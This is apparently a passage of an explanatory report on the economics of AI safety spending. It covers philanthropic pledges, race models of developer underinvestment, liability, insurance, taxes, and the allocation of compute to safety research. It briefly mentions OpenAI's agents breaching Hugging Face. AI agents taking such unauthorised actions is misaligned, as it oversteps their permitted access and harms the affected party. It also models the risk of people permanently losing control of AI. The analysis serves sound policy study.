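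Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. According to thezvi, pledging shares to charity also gives employees some power over the company, because they receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge.

The company itself plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the same price. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic will own the fund as an ordinary company. The fund therefore won't have to pay out a minimum amount each year or file public tax returns, as a charitable foundation would. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and that the shares won't pay for lobbying or political donations.

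It is unclear how much of this money will go to safety research. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has said little about what the fund will support, and its main example was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation and supports global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

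The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes biological threats and young people's safety as well as the safety of AI models. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave only $7.6 million to all causes in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

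The OpenAI Foundation wants to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research on model safety. A tester who accepted its money might have to judge OpenAI, whose success makes the foundation richer. Moskovitz has a similar tie to Anthropic as an early investor, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

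These ties don't show that any funder has suppressed criticism. Donors have paid for some of the outside scrutiny of developers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports, for example, that Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than the total it is expected to get from philanthropy in 2026. But the amount depends on share prices. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026. They had roughly tripled in value by November, and a fall in the shares could shrink them just as quickly. Stan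 warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Donors could reduce that risk by selling shares early and holding other investments, so that a crash in AI stocks would not force safety researchers to abandon their work.

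## Why might competing developers spend too little on safety?

Developers' incentives matter most because developers control far more money and compute than the donors and governments that fund safety research. Economic theory gives reasons to expect developers to spend too little, since much of the harm from an accident falls on other people and a developer that spends time on safety can lose its place in the market.

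### The harm that other people bear

A developer that cares only about profit keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves it a dollar of its own expected loss. Society would want it to continue until the last dollar saved a dollar of everyone's expected loss. If $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident after the developer has spent $x$, the two stopping points satisfy

$$-p'(x_d)\,L_d = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -p'(x_s)\,L_s = 1$$

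where $L_d$ is what an accident costs the developer, $L_s$ is what it costs everyone including the developer, and $-p'$ is how much one more dollar lowers the chance.

In a hypothetical example, an accident would cost the developer $6 billion in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost society as a whole, including the developer, $100 billion. The chance of the accident is 8% if the developer spends nothing on safety, and each $100 million it spends halves that chance.

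| Spent on safety | Chance of an accident | What the last $100m saves the developer | What it saves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 4% | $240m | $4bn |
| $200m | 2% | $120m | $2bn |
| $300m | 1% | $60m | $1bn |
| $400m | 0.5% | $30m | $500m |
| $500m | 0.25% | $15m | $250m |
| $600m | 0.125% | $7.5m | $125m |
| $700m | 0.0625% | $3.75m | $62.5m |

The developer stops spending on safety at $200 million, because the next $100 million would save it only $60 million. Society would choose to spend $600 million, since the additional $400 million would cut everyone's expected loss by almost $1.9 billion.

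Developers do bear some of the harm their models cause. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If nobody can show which model helped a criminal write malware, the developer's own loss, $L_d$, may be close to zero.

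Competition widens the gap between what a developer spends on safety and what would be best for society. Suppose each $100 million of safety work also delays the product, costing the developer $50 million in profit that goes to rivals. Each $100 million of safety work then costs the developer $150 million in total, so it spends only $100 million on safety and the chance of an accident doubles to 4%. The best amount for society is still $600 million, provided the rivals serve those customers equally well, because the rivals gain the profit the developer loses.

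### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

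A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams can gain more by cutting corners when $\mu$ is small, because a reckless team can then beat a more skilled one. When $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of $1/n$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

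$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if that number is above 1. At this level no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu=2$ and $e=1$:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
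| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in each row. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it would bring the five-team risks down to 20%, 44% and 45%.

In the model, knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the second team has no reason to undercut it. The leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, then equals its lead divided by $e$, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity ($e = 1$), the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

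These numbers illustrate the logic and aren't predictions about real companies. The model also assumes that cutting corners helps a team win. Safety training often causes only a small measured loss of capability, which corresponds to a large $\mu$ and a fairly safe race. But a developer can still lose its lead through testing and delay.

Some experimental evidence suggests that weak competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. The result may not carry over to companies, because a board has more at stake than a volunteer in a game and more people who might object to its decisions.

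### Does cheaper compute make the race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as luck, whereas real developers buy much of it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the compute used for performance and safety, $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure productivity, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The most important parameter, $\theta$, sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, but a disaster harms all developers.

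Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of both, so it can help or hurt. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes disaster less likely only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $\theta$ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1, an 86% chance, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If $\theta$ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise to 10.7 to 1, a 91% chance.

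Nobody knows $\theta$ for frontier models. Experiments on the alignment tax measure a different quantity, which is how much a safety technique reduces capability. Jensen and colleagues also solved their model only for many sets of numbers, so they have no general proof of their results.

### What newer models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two causes of underspending by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. If one rule sets the pace for all developers, the threshold is 0.25% a month, just enough to make up for receiving profits later. A developer racing against two others has a much higher threshold:

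$$3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% = 8.25\%$$

The factor of three appears because each developer counts only its own third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5% is the value of a better chance of beating the others to the prize. In this model, the three racing developers finish a critical period of AI progress in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

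The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research, so the prize's large share of the threshold is mostly a result of that choice. When he starts from 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Even the common rule serves only the developers' combined interests and ignores losses to everyone else.

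One might expect a big enough catastrophe to frighten developers into slowing down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the race is already under way. In simplified form, let $V$ be the value of finishing first, $S$ the value of finishing second, and $pD$ the expected cost of a catastrophe that would hit both competitors. If the rival will deploy anyway, the comparison is

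$$(V - pD) - (S - pD) = V - S$$

so the catastrophe cancels out, however large it is. This depends on the danger being the same whoever goes first. It fails if waiting makes the rival wait too, or gives either company time to make its system safer. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors decide before the race starts and can agree to hold back when the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

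Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that profit-seeking companies can also restrain each other during a race. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to move while safety knowledge advances steadily. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

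Their formulas show when pacing pays better than racing for two firms that start level. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, pacing pays better once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5% a year. The firms may still race, because either one could take some of the other's profits by speeding up alone.

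Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. They find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Real developers can respond too, so openness about unreleased AI models is probably more helpful than Armstrong's model implies.

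### Do developers have enough reasons of their own?

Developers have less reason to underspend on safety if it also earns them money. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it believes the market will reward safe and reliable AI, but it also describes safety work as resource-intensive with an unclear return, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Delaying a new model by six months could be expensive, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This doesn't show that customers ignore safety, because new models may also be more reliable.

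A developer would do some safety work for profit alone because it improves the product, as InstructGPT's training did. But preventing people from using a model to make weapons brings no such reward.

Reputation also affects how much developers spend on safety. OpenAI's safety work grew faster after its agents breached Hugging Face, and Dagens PS relays press reports that the company later stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because of the cybersecurity threat. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence than statements of concern. They also involved dangers that people could easily connect to a particular company.

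Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement shows. But the victims in that case were identifiable, and the company had kept the book files. Someone whose bank account is emptied with the help of an AI model may not know that a model was involved, and so may not sue its developer.

Fear of regulation may lead companies to adopt voluntary safeguards, since good behaviour gives legislators less reason to act, but it can also lead them to lobby. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argued that race dynamics lead large developers to lobby for deregulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long run.

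These motives give developers good reason to prevent failures that annoy customers or make headlines, but much less reason to prevent harm to strangers that nobody can trace to them, or a catastrophe whose damage would exceed the company's worth. The evidence that developers underspend on those dangers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underspend on safety in general, though no one has measured the gap. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

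### What developers say about slowing down alone

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of frontier models so that safety work could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It said its call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, for which it thinks current safeguards are inadequate.

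thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way, TechCentral.ie reports. The company is thus willing to act alone only on the measure that puts it at less of a disadvantage, as the race models would predict.

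Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that such unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still lowers the risk of catastrophe. If one of three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize they could speed up.

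A company has other reasons to ask for a joint slowdown. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, quoted in Dagens PS, suspects that some of the warnings were marketing before the companies sold shares. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics worry government intervention could protect established firms. A developer can also support a rule with little risk if it doesn't expect the rule to be adopted.

### Liability and insurance

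Liability brings the developer's own loss from an accident closer to society's total loss. If the developer in the first example had to pay for half of the harm to others, an accident would cost it $53 billion instead of $6 billion. It would then spend $500 million on safety, close to the $600 million that would be best for society. But a company can't lose more than it has. If the developer were worth only $15 billion, it would spend only $300 million on safety, however large the possible damages.

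No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Tan argues that the threat of damages can still deter a reckless launch, because a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be that severe. In his model with two competitors, the penalty removes the incentive to deploy too early only if it equals the harm to both.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. Insurers would then demand minimum precautions, and they have no competing research projects to favour. Full cover for the $100 billion accident would cost about $2 billion at a 2% risk and $1 billion at 1%, before the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would spend another $100 million on safety to get the lower price.

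Insurance encourages developers to spend on safety only if the insurer can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk, and safety tests are nowhere near that precise. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurance company they own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to inspect them, and its engineers would know what to look for. However, the owners might agree to be lenient with one another.

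### Taxes and subsidies

A tax on compute would reduce danger if $\theta$ is above the threshold that Jensen and colleagues found, but increase it if $\theta$ is below that threshold. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues in which taxes are not enough because developers disagree about the risk.

Subsidising one developer's compute can make disaster less or more likely, depending on the size of the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured company no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend heavily on safety. However, the government would in effect be creating a monopoly, and the result assumes that the winner gains nothing from better performance once it has won. A modest subsidy can increase the danger, even if it goes to the more careful developer, because a rival that falls behind may neglect safety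 to catch up.

A subsidy for safety work alone changes the developer's calculation more directly. If a government paid half the cost, the developer in the first example would spend $300 million instead of $200 million. But the developer would also have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research, and the two are already hard to separate.

### Sharing the research or the prize

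Developers could also pay for safety research together, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. Working separately, three developers like the one in the first example would each spend $200 million and have a 2% chance of an accident. If their research were useful to all three, they would jointly spend $300 million, or $100 million each, and each developer's chance of an accident would fall to 1%. Each would still prefer that the other two pay.

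Developers still have a reason to race when they share safety research. In Gan's model, they respond to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk. Sharing capability findings would remove the reason to race, because nobody could get ahead. In Gan's ideal case, developers who publish everything at once slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

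Tan suggests sharing the prize instead. If first place is worth $100 billion and second place $10 billion, coming first is worth an extra $90 billion. If the developers make a binding promise that the winner will give the runner-up $40 billion, first place is worth $60 billion and second place $50 billion, so the difference falls to $10 billion.

### Rules for everyone

A rule that slows all developers equally lets each keep its place in the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, sets no limit on the speed of development. It provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and creates no new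 regulatory requirements.

Such audits might encourage more safety work, but in Gan's model that work has a limited effect. If every developer raised the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, developers would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

Amodei has called for binding rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. Companies that privately agreed on a pace of AI development could breach competition law, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that it is unclear whether enforcers would allow such agreements. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

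An American rule would also leave out foreign developers. TechCentral.ie cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which include leading Chinese ones, trail closed models by only about four months on average. American companies could therefore lose their lead if the United States paused for a year. But followers save money by learning from the leaders' papers and models. If the leaders slowed down, followers would have less to learn from and might take longer than four months to catch up.

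## How much should be spent on safety, and who should give up the compute?

A government that wants developers to spend more on safety has to decide how much more. If chips are scarce, it also has to decide what the developers should stop doing with them.

### What a lower risk is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to a catastrophe that kills everyone. He compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

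In his simplest version, a society should spend a share $s$ of its income such that

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of catastrophe, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their yearly consumption. $\eta$ measures how effective the spending is, so a 1% rise in spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by $\eta$ per cent of its current level. Jones uses 0.01 for $\eta$ and 1% for $\delta$, both meant as low figures. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $V$ is about 180, and the right-hand side comes to 1.8%.

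His fuller version allows for danger that no amount of money can remove, and for each extra dollar doing less than the one before:

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

$\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives. $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate. In the main case $\delta_0$ is 1%, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both one half, and $T$ is ten years. Jones then changes one input at a time:

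| Case | Best share of GDP each year, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran the calculation ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

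These percentages look much too high by Jones's own values. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The equations in his March 2025 draft seem to set the benefit of ten years' spending against only one year of lost consumption. (The 1.8% has a similar problem. It is a share of one year's income, to be spread over the whole period.)

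Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes each ten-year answer apply to a risk ten times as high. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. With the other inputs unchanged, it is zero for any risk below about 2.4%, including the 1% in the main case. Counting one future generation raises the best amount for a 1% risk from zero to about 2.7% of GDP.

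So the case for very large spending depends on the risk being higher than Jones assumed. Many experts think it is. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the estimates weren't limited to the next ten years.

Moderate spending may be justified even if the risk is no higher, because the case for it depends on how much the first dollars achieve. In the main case, the first $29 billion, about 0.1% of annual American GDP, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk, but nobody has any evidence for that figure. If it removed 0.2%, it would save about 3,400 American lives on average, worth $34 billion. The field will receive about $1.9 billion in 2026 from philanthropists and the UK institute, so it might well have some cheap and useful work left to do, but it is much harder to believe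 that it could make good use of 8% of GDP.

Governments can justify spending more on safety without valuing future generations, though valuing them would raise the amount further. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider cost-benefit analysis a better guide for democratic governments than longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Longtermism implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for a slightly better chance of humanity's survival.

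### Gan's three uses of compute

More money doesn't immediately produce more chips, so in his paper on allocating frontier compute, Gan asks who should give up compute. Unlike his race model from the previous section, the model in this paper has a single developer and a regulator. At the start, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

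The model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the same as in the race model. Catastrophe here means people permanently losing control of AI. Both numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". The company's stock of compute doubles every six months.

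Capability grows with the square root of the compute used for research. If the developer halves the share of compute that goes to research, progress at first falls to 71% of its former speed. Progress that would have taken 18 months would take 25.5 months if it stayed at that speed, but it takes 22.1 because the company keeps getting more chips.

Safety knowledge grows each month by

$$0.086 \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)$$

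where $s$ is now safety's share of compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers also learn from watching their models in use. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the accumulated knowledge is $S$, it multiplies all later danger by $e^{-S}$. A year of safety work at 5% of compute gives $S$ of about 1.03, which removes 64% of the danger from then on.

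Some of the risk builds up with each month that a capable model is in use. The rest comes from each advance in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each advance, but it also adds months of exposure.

The regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No advance may come more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received from services over the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of customers' compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces their compute by 22% but the value by only 11.5%.

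### Why safety compute should come early

Gan first leaves capability research alone and takes all the extra compute from customers. Each of these plans uses up the full 11.5%:

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting with more than a third for safety | 51.0% |

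The last plan lowers safety's share at each stage until it is back at 5% about halfway through the growth in capability. Safety discoveries are more valuable early than in the final month because they protect against everything that follows. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, since the company has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker.

This result depends on two assumptions about safety research. Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a given share of compute in the first month as in the last, when the company has eight times as many chips. If learning depended on the number of chips instead, one of the reasons to spend early would disappear. He also assumes that better models don't make safety researchers more productive. In his model, shifting safety compute towards the end could be better only if their productivity rose more than threefold over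 the period.

Researchers disagree about whether safety research needs more capable AI. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes one view, that much of the important work needs only theory or old models such as GPT-2, and that better models mostly add new dangers. The opposing view is that safety research advances along with capability. AI Futures Project leans towards the second view, arguing that extra time is most valuable late in AI development because smarter AI systems can help with the research. If that is right, a developer that spent its safety compute early would have less left when its researchers could make the most use of it.

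### When research should give up the compute instead

Taking compute from capability research indirectly hurts customers, because better models arrive later and the developer has to wait longer before it can switch its research chips to serving customers. Each percentage point of compute moved from research to safety delays that switch by about three days.

Suppose the developer already devotes 14.8% of its compute to safety and wants to add a little more. Gan calculates that taking it from research lowers the danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge gets extra time to grow. But taking it from research also delays the point when research ends and releases its compute. If customers could immediately use all of that compute, they would get 95% of the total. Taking from research would then destroy 68% more of the value of their services than taking from them directly,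 so customers would be the better source. If they could never use more than their original 45%, taking from research would destroy 6% less of that value, and research would be the better source.

Compute for safety should come from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the compute, and from research if they would end up with less. At 63.5%, the two sources are equally good.

The threshold is higher if customers would hardly miss their last few chips but badly need their first ones, because taking a lot of compute from them then does serious harm. It also rises with the size of the sacrifice. If society is willing to lose more than about 30% of the value of services over the period, taking further compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from research.

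The best source of safety compute also depends on how the developer already divides its compute, because losing one percentage point barely slows research that has a large share. Gan finds that above a research share of 64%, the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers can use. He cites Anthropic's prospectus, which shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. He concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability research.

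Anthropic may not be over the line, though, as Gan acknowledges. The 73% includes free users, safety research and the company's own use of Claude. Subtracting the earlier sections' estimates of at most $640 million for free users and roughly $360 million for safety leaves about 62%. Free users may have cost less, which would raise the figure, but some of the internal use of Claude was probably not research, which would lower it.

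Gan also makes an argument that doesn't depend on an exact share. Anthropic gives up immediate revenue for research partly to stay ahead of rivals. Staying ahead is worth a lot to Anthropic but much less to society, so a regulator would be more willing than Anthropic to cut research.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan describes his numbers as the consequences of one scenario, not estimates. The fall from 75% to 51% depends most on the productivity of safety research. He set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%, another figure from AI Futures Project's example. If safety research were a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9%, and devoting 14.5% of compute to safety throughout would lower it only to 96.8%.

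The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the experts. If the danger instead continued from that level and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the same plan would lower the chance of catastrophe from almost 100% to 99%.

The proportional benefit is similar when the starting risk is lower. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the best twelve-stage plan that takes compute from customers lowers it to 14%. The threshold stays at 63.5%, so people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on who should give up the compute.

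### Minimum shares for safety

Some proposals would set by law how developers divide their compute. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The group wants these minimums in force by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members disagree about whether to slow development sharply now, but all support starting with a trial, such as a safety minimum of 5–20%.

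The full proposal would reverse a frontier developer's priorities. Anthropic's shares below are rough estimates from its accounts and the one week in which it measured safety's share of its research compute:

| Use of compute | Gan's starting point | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | AI Futures Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research and internal use | 50% | about 62% | at most 5% |
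| Safety research | 5% | about 4% | at least 25% |
| Answering users | 45% | about 34% | at least 70% |

Customers would get twice as much compute as now, and Anthropic's revenue might rise for a while. Capability research would lose compute, which would hurt future customers and shareholders who are counting on better models.

AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety work would also advance capability, as much as an extra 5% of compute would. By Gan's formula, cutting research from 50% of compute to an effective 10% would stretch the 18 months to about 28. That delay of about 10 months is just within his 12-month limit, and within the year or so that AI Futures Project estimates China would need to catch up if American developers stopped altogether. If the safety work didn't advance capability at all, the period would last 33 months, and the 15-month delay would exceed Gan's limit.

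Other proposals are less specific about the numbers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes acting only if automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Developers would then have an incentive to move compute and staff from the risky research to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the call for a slower pace described in the previous section. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

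A legal minimum would also need more careful wording than OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered only 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. A minimum set as a share of each month's total compute would grow with the company.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A minimum share, like a subsidy for safety work, gives a developer a reason to relabel its other research as safety, and the developer knows far more than a regulator about what that research is for.

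The AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish the code and results produced with their safety compute. Auditors would check that these had been published, without having to decide what each project was for. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and share the findings with its competitors.

But publication could make the safety research worse. A company that doesn't want to reveal how its best model works may run the published experiments on an older or simpler one, leaving problems specific to the best model unstudied. AI Futures Project would let developers withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. It also suggests starting with a minimum of 5%, so that little is lost if companies spend all of it on capability, and raising the minimum once the rules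 work.

The minimum for customers has loopholes too. A developer could sell access to an outside firm, have it generate training data and buy the data back. That compute would count as serving a customer even though it helped build the next model. AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with employee-level access would look for violations, and protected whistleblowers would provide a further check.

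Developers don't yet keep the records that such auditors would need. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute as a whole instead of by workload, and its estimate that 6% of research compute went to safety relied on staff labelling a week's work as best they could.

Gan's results suggest that auditors should first measure whether safety work also speeds up capability. He considers a regulator that must set the shares of compute before learning how safety research works. Under the 11.5% limit, not knowing how productive the research is raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best informed choice. Not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability can raise it by 5.9 points. If safety work does speed up capability, moving compute to it delays progress less and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more compute for safety.

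### Can anyone calculate with such uncertain risks?

An obvious objection to all these estimates is that their most important inputs are made up. The corrected version of Jones's calculation gives zero for a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, and we can't find out by experiment which is right. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones says he can't give the exact number.

One reply is that governments have to choose how much to spend anyway. Spending almost nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. A formula at least shows which of these a government is assuming and what evidence would change the answer. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to use its result as the budget.

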